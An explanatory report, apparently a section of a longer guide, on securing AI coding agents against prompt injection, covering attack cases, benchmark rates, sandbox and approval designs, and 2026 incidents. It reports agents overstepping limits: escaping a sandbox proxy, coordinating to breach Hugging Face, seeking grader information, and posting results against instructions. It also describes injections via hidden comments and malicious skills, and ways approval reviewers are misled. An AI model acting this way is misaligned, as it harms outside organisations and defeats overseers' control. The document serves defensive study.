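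A coding agent needs to act on some instructions outside the user's request, such as a bug report that asks for a change or a contributor guide that explains how to run the tests. It therefore can't guard against hidden instructions by ignoring everything outside the request, and an attacker can try to make harmful instructions resemble the legitimate ones.

### Where a coding agent meets untrusted text

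| Material | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests and comments | Anyone with a GitHub account, if the project is public |
| Documentation and code comments | The maintainers, and contributors whose changes they accept |
| Web pages | Whoever runs the site or can post on it |
| Tool output | Whoever supplied the data, such as a customer placing an order |
| Shared skills | Anyone who can publish in the store that distributes them |

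Some of this text is invisible to people. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, but an agent that reads the raw text receives them. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a bug report filed with the Gemini CLI project in July 2026. The report looked ordinary, but according to the paper, it contained a hidden comment with instructions for the project's duplicate-finding agent to expose its repository access token.

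Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million public issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 2,281 cases, but only 43 were attacks, about one for every 3.3 million items searched. More than half of the attacks targeted maintainers' own agents, and one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had evidently studied the project. The search didn't cover attacks in visible text, so the true number of attacks is probably higher.

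Two-thirds of the hidden passages were messages that projects used to coordinate their own agents. These messages are a weakness because anyone who can comment can imitate them. In ten projects, the messages recorded approvals or skipped checks.

A skill is a reusable set of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on ClawHub, a public store of skills for the agent OpenClaw. Security researchers found 1,184 malicious skills there, 677 of them from a single account. The skills stole passwords, private keys and cryptocurrency, and 91% included prompt injections. An ordinary virus scanner can miss such a skill because the harmful part may be a sentence in plain English.

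### The three conditions and the Rule of Two

Willison identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on these conditions but defines two of them more broadly.

| Willison's condition | Meta's property |
|---|---|
| Exposure to untrusted content | **A:** processes untrustworthy inputs |
| Access to private data | **B:** has access to sensitive systems or private data |
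| A way to send data out | **C:** changes state or communicates externally |

Willison advises users to avoid combining all three. A single MCP server can combine them, as GitHub's did when it could read strangers' issues, read private projects and create pull requests.

Meta's rule is that an agent should have no more than two of the three properties in a session. If a task needs all three and can't be split into fresh sessions, the agent needs supervision, either by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable check. Because Meta's definitions include access to sensitive systems and the ability to change state, the rule also covers an injection that deletes a database without stealing anything.

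### One agent in four configurations

Suppose the company's order software is a public project, and an agent fixes bugs that strangers report. Its sandbox lets it write only in the workspace. In each configuration below, the model follows a malicious instruction in a bug report. "Offline" means none of the agent's tools can send data out, and "secrets" are the live database's password and a file of customer addresses.

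| Configuration | Willison's conditions | Meta's properties | Harm still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, public repository | Untrusted content | A | Deleted work, or harmful code in the proposed fix |
| Offline, secrets | Untrusted content, private data | A, B | The same, plus secrets copied into files that somebody later publishes |
| Online, public repository | Untrusted content, a way to send data out | A, C | Deleted work, harmful code, downloaded malware, or attacks on other sites |
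| Online, secrets | All three | A, B, C | All of these, plus immediate theft of the secrets and damage to the live database |

In the table, only changes outside the sandbox count as property C. Meta does not specify whether edits in a disposable workspace count. If they do, almost every coding agent has property C, and the offline agent with secrets breaks the Rule of Two.

Taking the agent offline makes the database password much less dangerous, because the agent can't connect to the database. But the agent could still copy the password into the code, and anyone could read it once the company published the fix.

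If the secrets are removed, an agent that stays online can't leak them, but it must also have no credential that can change a remote service. A token that could push to the project would put the agent in the last row.

Willison describes an attack on Google's Antigravity coding tool in his posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”. PromptArmor showed that an integration guide on a web page could make the tool collect credentials and code from a user's workspace and send them to a malicious site.

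Other harms need no outgoing channel. *SkillShield* (2026) lists deleted files and backdoors (hidden ways into a program) among the possible results of an injection. A backdoor in the order software would do nothing in an offline sandbox, but it would let the attacker in when the company ran the software on its servers.

### When useful work needs all three

Much useful work combines all three conditions. The agent in the date example read a bug report, had access to customers' orders and used the network. If strangers could file such reports, the agent would break both rules.

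Sometimes a condition can be removed with little loss. For the date repair, a copy of the orders without customers' details would be enough. For an internal coding agent that must change live systems, Meta suggests filtering its inputs by author so that it reads only trusted text. That wouldn't work for an agent whose job is to answer strangers' bug reports.

An agent's configuration can also change during a task. In Meta's example, the agent starts online without private data, then permanently loses its outgoing connection before it gains access to internal systems. For the date repair, the agent could research libraries online, then lose its connection before receiving the orders. Any malicious text from the web would remain in the conversation and could affect the fix, but the agent could no longer send the orders out.

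A fresh session removes the earlier conversation, but files or notes from it may reintroduce the malicious text. Meta acknowledges that some tasks will be hard to fit within the rule, such as background work where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

Neither rule stops an offline agent from leaving harmful code for someone else to run. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Me, Import This*, showed that a malicious skill could make models favour a library chosen by the attacker during ordinary programming tasks. They tested small open models and measured whether the library appeared in the output, so their results don't establish how often a leading agent would install it. But the attack can work even if the agent never installs the library, because adding it to the project's requirements can pass it on to the next programmer.

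This harm falls under the fourth premise of the argument for bounding agents, which is that somebody checks what leaves the boundary. Meta says its rule supplements principles such as least privilege, and warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail.

### How often injections succeed

A success rate for prompt injection is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. In a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

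If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38% after ten attempts and 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99% after 100. The lower measured rates suggest that attacks almost always fail in some situations and succeed easily in others.

Attack success rates also vary with the kind of work the agent does. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

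Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes a more detailed coding test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic ran the test with and without probes, which check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The table shows results with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

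| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |

Fewer than one attempt in a hundred succeeded against Opus 5 without probes, but the attacker still broke a third of the scenarios. Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.6 had in February. These figures don't show whether Opus 4.8 was weaker or the attacker was stronger, but they do show that later models may not match an earlier model's score of zero.

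The test attacker had an unusual advantage because it had practised on the same 40 scenarios. A real attacker typically doesn't know exactly how an agent is set up and risks detection with every attempt. However, the test attacker had practised against earlier models, so one trained directly against Opus 5 might do better.

Comparisons between companies are harder to interpret. Anthropic also reports results on a benchmark of 28 coding, computer-use and tool-use scenarios, built by Gray Swan, government institutes and several developers. Its 1,130 attacks came from a public competition and were selected because they worked on many models. An attacker succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, compared with 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna.

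In OpenAI's own tests, those three models ranked in the opposite order, so even the ranking of one company's models can depend on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that instructions hidden in material the models read succeeded an average of 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

Independent researchers have measured much higher rates with slightly older models. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) placed injections in project files and gave agents ordinary requests.

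| Agent and model | Attack succeeded while preparing the environment | Attack succeeded while running tests |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | 51.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 17.1% | 11.8% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6% | 12.5% |

GPT-5.4 was over four times as vulnerable in Codex as in OpenCode when it ran tests, so a vulnerability rate measured for a model alone may not apply to a product built on it. In the same task, the agents alerted users in only 2.5 to 10.3% of runs.

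*CARI* (2026) found that commercial harnesses reduced the success of its attacks but did not stop them. The success rate fell from 84.7% in mini-SWE-agent to 61.3% in Codex with GPT-5.4-mini, and from 98.0% in mini-SWE-agent to 58.7% in Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The commercial agents never carried out the attacks that changed file permissions or added a login key, but they installed an untrusted library in at least 93% of runs. Results from the original attacks don't show whether the agents resisted the harmful actions themselves or only obvious descriptions of them.

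The laboratory rates are better evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve than of how often an average user will be attacked, because the laboratory attacks are not a sample of what agents encounter in ordinary work. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 real attacks from GitHub against five models, a small, fast model carried out 19% of them.

### Training and filtering

Better models can reduce the risk considerably. In Anthropic's coding test without probes, the attack success rate was 92% lower for Opus 5 than for Opus 4.8. Probes cut the remaining rate for Opus 5 by about two-thirds. They made little difference for Mythos 5, where the attacker broke more scenarios with probes than without, possibly by chance.

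A filter can't guarantee safety if an attacker can keep trying. Willison criticises products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security. If such a filter faced twenty different malicious issues, one would get through on average.

Filters may also block legitimate work. The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI* benchmark therefore includes ten harmless tasks alongside 35 with injections. Its agents had a defensive prompt and worked offline with dummy secrets. None of the models raised a false alarm, but ten tasks are too few to rule out false alarms in everyday use.

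A simpler defense is to remove hidden text before the model receives it. When Nakibly and Babo stripped out HTML comments, none of the 43 attacks succeeded against the five models. This would be a sensible default for an agent that reads public issues, but it doesn't help with instructions in visible text. It would also disable the hidden messages that some projects use to coordinate their own agents.

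OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Later improvements make successful attacks rarer, but they don't justify giving an agent permissions that would let a successful attack cause a disaster.

### Limiting the consequences

Defences that limit permissions still work when the model follows an attacker's instructions. Willison lists more than a dozen AI products that researchers had shown to be vulnerable to data theft. He says the vendors fixed almost all the flaws promptly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave.

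Anthropic claimed in 2025 that its sandbox keeps even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated". This is too strong in general, because data can still leave through a permitted site and a programmer may later run harmful code from the workspace.

Another approach, information-flow control, tracks how untrusted text influences an agent's actions. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* says that Microsoft's FIDES uses it to prevent injections deterministically. Such a system could refuse to send an email if a stranger's text had influenced its contents. The rules are harder to write for a coding agent that is supposed to change a program in response to a stranger's bug report.

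Jiang and colleagues propose four levels of trust for skills. At the lowest level, where unknown skills start, the agent sees only a skill's name and description. At the higher levels, it may load the skill's instructions, then act under supervision, and finally act alone. Loading the instructions is safe only if the harness blocks the agent's tools while the model reads them, because otherwise the model could act on a malicious instruction immediately.

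Limits are easiest to set for narrow jobs. An agent that looks for duplicate issues only needs to read public issues and return the number of a match, so it can work without a shell or a token that can change the repository. If the agent had neither, the hidden comment in the Gemini CLI report could have caused little more than a wrong match. An agent that repairs a bug needs to edit and usually run code, so somebody still has to check its fix before using it.

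## Who approves what the agent does

A sandbox determines what an agent can do, while an approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. The two are easy to confuse because a blocked command often leads to an approval prompt, where a person or a reviewing model decides whether to accept an action before it runs. The prompt provides protection only if that person or model can recognise a harmful action and refuse it.

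### Two settings in Codex

OpenAI gives Codex one setting for the sandbox and another for approvals. These are the main combinations:

| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | What Codex does |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | `on-request` | Reads files, and asks before it edits, runs commands or uses the network |
| Read-only | `never` | Reads files and cannot ask for more |
| Workspace-write | `on-request` | Edits and runs commands in the workspace, and asks before it edits elsewhere or uses the network |
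| Workspace-write | `untrusted` | Edits in the workspace, and asks before any command outside a set of known-safe reads |
| Full access | None | Acts without limits or questions |

The effect of the `never` approval setting depends on the sandbox. It is strict in a tight sandbox, because the agent can't request an exception, but it removes the last check on an agent that has full access.

The recommended Codex settings are `workspace-write` with `on-request` approvals for folders under version control, and `read-only` for others. A more detailed policy can let some kinds of approval requests reach the user and automatically reject the rest.

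### One blocked request, four answers

Suppose Codex is repairing the London branch's dates in workspace-write mode with the network off. The model needs recent orders, so it outputs a `curl` command that the sandbox would block. There are four possible answers:

- **Deny:** Under `never`, the command fails and the model receives an error. It has to work from the one date in the failing test, and will probably miss the second format.
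- **Ask the user:** Codex shows the programmer the command and waits. If the programmer has gone to lunch, the repair waits too.
- **Ask a reviewing model:** A second model approves or denies the request, usually within seconds.
- **Allow for the session:** The programmer accepts this type of action until the session ends. If the harness counts every `curl` command to the order service as one type, permission to fetch orders also covers deleting them.

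OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how Codex uses a separate agent to review proposed actions. The reviewer receives the proposed action, the user's messages, the first agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and outputs. It can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions if the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the policy forbids critical-risk ones.

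After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to use a workaround to get the same result. The agent must find a materially safer method or ask the user. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

OpenAI stresses that Auto-review changes only who answers approval requests, not the sandbox's limits. The agent may still do more outside the sandbox, with good or bad results, if the reviewer accepts requests that the programmer would have refused.

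### What the text of a command leaves out

Users write command filters to reduce the number of approval prompts. These filters allow a command, block it or prompt the user for approval, depending on the command's text. A Codex rule might allow every command that begins with `cargo test`, which runs a Rust project's tests. OpenAI recommends narrow rules like this over a rule that allows `python`, which would let the model run any Python program it can write.

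Many users write broad permission rules. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule that allowed some shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic says 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, but does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a "sizable minority" of users at OpenAI who allowed every command beginning with `python`. They also found a rule that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no sandbox or approvals.

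Even a narrow rule can permit something harmful if a command it allows runs code from another file. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build output and rebuilds the program. `make` runs commands listed in the project's `Makefile`, and the `clean` entry deletes only the `build` folder in one project but the source code and git history in another. A filter that checks only the command cannot distinguish the two cases.

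A person reading an approval prompt may have the same difficulty. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show only the raw command on a single line.

Wu, Chen and colleagues built Caper, which tries each command before anyone approves it. Caper saves a snapshot of a container, runs the command in that container with the network off, and gives a reviewing model a short report of the files the command changed, the protected files it read and the connections it attempted. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

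The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a project's own tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without the report, the reviewing model blocked the command in 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report, it blocked the command in 1.0% of the harmless twins and still blocked it in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks.

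Caper turns off the network because it cannot undo anything that leaves the container. A malicious tool could also appear harmless during the trial and do damage later, and the benchmark contains no such tool.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to permission prompts after answering many of them. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025 partly to reduce this fatigue, since commands inside the sandbox can run without a prompt.

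Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. It described the reduction as safe, but the figure measures only interruptions, and Anthropic did not report how many harmful actions happened with and without the sandbox.

Acceptance rates are weak evidence of safety or carelessness. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the rate was 97%. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would accept nearly all of them. OpenAI's reviewing model, which doesn't get tired, approved 99.1% of the requests it received.

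Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. This suggests that they pay more attention to the direction of the work than to commands, though plans may simply deserve rejection more often.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. At some point in each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

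The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have approved things more readily from the start, so fatigue may explain only part of the decline. But programmers at work would have to be several times more careful than the testers for such prompts to be a dependable check.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that asking a person about more actions can let more harm through. Anthropic's figures illustrate how. Suppose a person catches 5% of dangerous commands when asked about everything, but 17% of the ones they see when asked only occasionally. A filter that sent them just 29% of the dangerous commands would do equally well, because 0.29 × 17% ≈ 5%. If it sent them half, they would catch 8.5% of all dangerous commands. This assumes that fewer prompts would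 keep people as alert as the testers were early on, which nobody tested.

### How approval changes with experience

People let Claude Code act more freely as they get used to it. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions (The Decoder, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*). Blockchain News reports that this rose to more than 40% for users with 750 sessions, and that experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

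Experienced users may thus have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stopping it when it goes wrong. That can rescue a repair that is heading in the wrong direction, but it is little use against a deletion that takes less than a second.

The trend may also reflect preferences users had from the start. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces text from Anthropic's study, notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time. Some users may have changed the setting once they knew the product better. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a later survey of software practitioners' permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to finish. Designers should therefore be cautious about having a harness treat those approvals as permission for similar actions in future.

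By August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all permission checks turned off. The realistic options for those users were to have a model review the agent's actions or to have no review.

### Reviewing models at Anthropic and OpenAI

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether an action may run. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without review. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go to the classifier unless a user's narrow rule already allows them.

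The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. Anthropic left these out so that neither the agent's justifications nor instructions hidden in a file could influence the classifier's decision. Codex's reviewer does receive tool output, which gives it more context but also exposes it to any malicious text in that output.

Auto mode decides in two stages. A fast filter blocks anything doubtful, and a slower stage reconsiders what the filter blocked. In Anthropic's tests, the slower stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions. But it also raised the share of missed actions from 6.6% to 17% across 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

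| Reviewer | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 10,000 actions from staff sessions | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real actions beyond the user's wishes | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Missed 5.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Real requests from staff sessions | Denied 0.9% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic actions beyond the user's wishes | Missed 9.7% |
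| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections of three kinds | Missed 0.7% |

Each company tested its own product on its own cases, so readers cannot use the table to rank the products. The 17% represents only nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to clean up a pull request does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

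Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers stopped. Anthropic concludes that auto mode is safer than leaving prompts to a typical user. In an earlier post, the company said the mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and advised against using it in place of careful review for high-stakes infrastructure.

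Auto mode became the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says it is the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. A project's own settings cannot turn it on, so opening a downloaded project can't switch a user to an automatic reviewer.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops to ask a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. They illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three.

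The researchers do not consider Auto-review a guarantee. Their own testers found ways to mislead it, and a model that deliberately hid its purpose could make a harmful request look harmless. An agent can also do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.

### Outside tests of both companies' claims

Wu, Chen and colleagues ran auto mode in the official Claude Code program on the tasks with hidden harm, and harm occurred in 62.7% of them. Replacing the classifier with Caper reduced the rate to 6.9%. On SABER, a broader benchmark of risky development tasks, the same change reduced the rate from 14.8% to 10.0%.

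The results of this test show a limitation of the design, since a classifier that receives only messages and tool calls cannot detect what a project's script will do. They do not measure the product that customers get, because neither the agent nor the classifier used an Anthropic model. The researchers left out Codex's Auto-review because most of the harm in their benchmarks happens inside the workspace and would never reach Auto-review.

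*Ajar* (2026) tests auto mode with Claude Sonnet 5. Auto mode allowed every action the researchers tried when the instruction for it was in the user's own message. This fits its purpose of following the user's wishes, but a user who pastes in a bad command may get no warning. Anthropic says some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, should stay blocked even when the user asks for them.

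Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review. But attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode, so the test shows little about what the classifier added. Auto-review did seem to help Codex, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded without it. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these results.

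### Approve each action, or review the finished change?

Supporters of frequent approval argue that it gives people real control, because they know what they meant and can stop an action before it has any effect. Critics reply that constant prompts teach people to click "allow" out of habit, and that people would use their limited attention better by reviewing the finished change.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some support to frequent approval. Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent doing everyday tasks such as email and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group had to approve each action, another relied on a model to review actions, and a third set rules in advance to allow, query or forbid each type of action.

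Requiring a person to approve every action blocked 20 percentage points more of the unwanted actions than the rules did, and the reviewing model blocked 14 points more than the rules. People in the third group, who used rules, chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that ran in that group.

Yan's figures imply that participants who had to review every action stopped about 60% of the unwanted ones, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, which described the actions in plain language, and had just practised judging similar actions. People may judge a few clear questions well and a long series of raw commands badly, which would explain the gap, but the experiments differ too much to establish this.

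The evidence against asking people to constantly approve shell commands is strong, but it doesn't rule out having them approve the few actions that matter most, provided the prompt explains what will happen.

### Where review of finished changes fails

An agent can do harm that never appears in the code it writes. The agent's change to `dates.py` would look the same if the agent had also cancelled an order or sent the customer list to a stranger.

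Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still pay little attention to its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 20% of all respondents kept logs or audits of what their agents did.

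Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action, including destructive commands, without close review. But developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice approved actions carelessly more often than those who didn't. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. The sample was not representative, and people may not describe their own habits accurately.

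The amount of code is another obstacle. In the same survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) argues for automated review for this reason.

Passing the tests doesn't settle the matter either. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) counts 6,973 fixes to Django that passed their original tests, of which stricter checks rejected 1,162, or 16.7%. The value of a reviewer then depends on two errors, accepting wrong fixes and rejecting correct ones. Suppose a reviewer accepts 30% of wrong fixes and rejects 10% of correct ones. Out of 1,000 fixes:

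- **Correct and accepted:** 833 × 0.9 ≈ 750
- **Wrong and accepted:** 167 × 0.3 ≈ 50

About 6% of the accepted fixes would still be wrong, down from 16.7%. That is too high for code that handles payments, for instance.

An automated reviewer may also lack information that it can't work out by reasoning. The speaker in a recorded talk with the same title as OpenAI's post, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, says that reviewers often don't know exactly what the developer intended or have the full environment. For example, a reviewer of the date repair could not know that the London branch puts the day first unless somebody had written it down.

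Finally, review may come too late. Wu, Chen and colleagues also tested YoloFS, which lets an agent undo file changes after each command. The agent left the damage in place in 35.3% of the tasks with hidden harm. Undoing file changes also could not have taken back a password the agent had already sent.

### The fourth premise, applied to approvals

The fourth premise of the argument for bounding is that anything that leaves the boundary is checked before it takes effect. An agent's actions have to be checked before the command runs, but its code can be checked once the work is finished, as long as nobody runs or publishes it first.

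Neither kind of check is reliable enough on its own to prevent serious harm. Auto mode missed 11% of the clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and the testers missed far more. If one mistaken approval could destroy the company's order records, it would be safer to give the agent a credential that can't delete them.

Narrow limits of this kind also reduce the number of approval requests people get. When agents keep requesting approval for ordinary work, OpenAI advises teams to adjust the sandbox first, for example by adding one more writable folder, instead of relying on the reviewer to keep approving the same requests.

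For the date repair, the agent could edit and test its copy of the project without asking. It would ask the programmer only once, for permission to fetch recent London orders with a read-only token, in a prompt that named the data and its destination. Before the code reached the company's servers, somebody would read the change to `dates.py` and the new line in the requirements file, and run the accepted tests in a clean container.

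## Cases in which agents went beyond their limits in 2026

Between April and July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real organisations and people outside the tests. The agents were attempting hacking exercises, which measure how well a model can attack computer systems. Their setup was much like a coding agent's and included a shell and a sandbox.

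The limits on these agents differed. OpenAI's sandbox was supposed to keep its agents off the internet, but they got out. Anthropic told its agents they had no internet access, but they did. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. In a fourth case, also at OpenAI, a model doing ordinary research posted its results on a public website against instructions.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

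ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. In July, OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. The three work at METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, and spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records.

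OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 also describes enforced limits. Agents ran in separate containers with no direct internet access. To install libraries, they contacted a package proxy called Artifactory, which fetched the libraries from outside and kept copies. This is much tighter than a typical allowlist, but the proxy could reach the internet. Like Hardy's compiler, it had more authority than the agents using it, so a flaw that let an agent control the proxy's requests would let that agent reach the internet too.

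Agents had been finding such flaws for weeks.

| Date | What agents did | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another on the proxy, then reached the internet through it | An internal team noticed some of this activity |
| Late June | Took administrator control of the proxy | Staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym test but advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the proxy until it failed | Rebuilt the proxy, closed the known flaw and resumed testing |
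| 8–13 July | Reached the internet through a different flaw and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the breach |
| 19–20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Followed up an alert, stopped the tests and linked its agents to the breach |

Cyber tests resumed on 7 July after the repair earlier that month, but agents were back on the internet just after midnight. The next day, one agent took control of the virtual machine around its container, but OpenAI's network controls still blocked it from the internet until it exploited the proxy.

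Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. The agents found its users' credentials on the public internet and used them along with flaws in its systems. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level access to a group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

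Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. It announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach four days later, when some of the credentials they had collected turned out to be ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the participants ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers.

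Many agents seem to have turned to the board because their tasks were impossible. The 198 tasks that no model has ever solved make up 22% of the 898 tasks, but OpenAI found that they accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed there. Participation also rose with the amount of reasoning an agent could do.

The two reports differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI says they wanted solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60% as mainly wanting information about the program that would grade them, and about 30% as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' logs.

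The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret strings. They believed a grader would read their logs and reject a string obtained the wrong way, but OpenAI used no such grader, so an agent could have submitted the string and passed.

OpenAI shut down the research model and removed the proxy from its research environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines with two separate layers of network limits, and forbids even indirect internet access. It is also expanding a system that monitors models' reasoning and actions. Staff are supposed to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the outside investigation did not assess OpenAI's remedies.

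### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of them, the earliest from April, had reached the real systems of three organisations.

In each run, Claude had to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access, and it didn't restrict where Claude could look. But the internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

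The statement about internet access was a false description of the environment, not a prohibition, so a model had some reason to treat whatever it found as part of the exercise if it believed the statement. The incidents are therefore most informative about what each model did when the evidence contradicted the prompt.

| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
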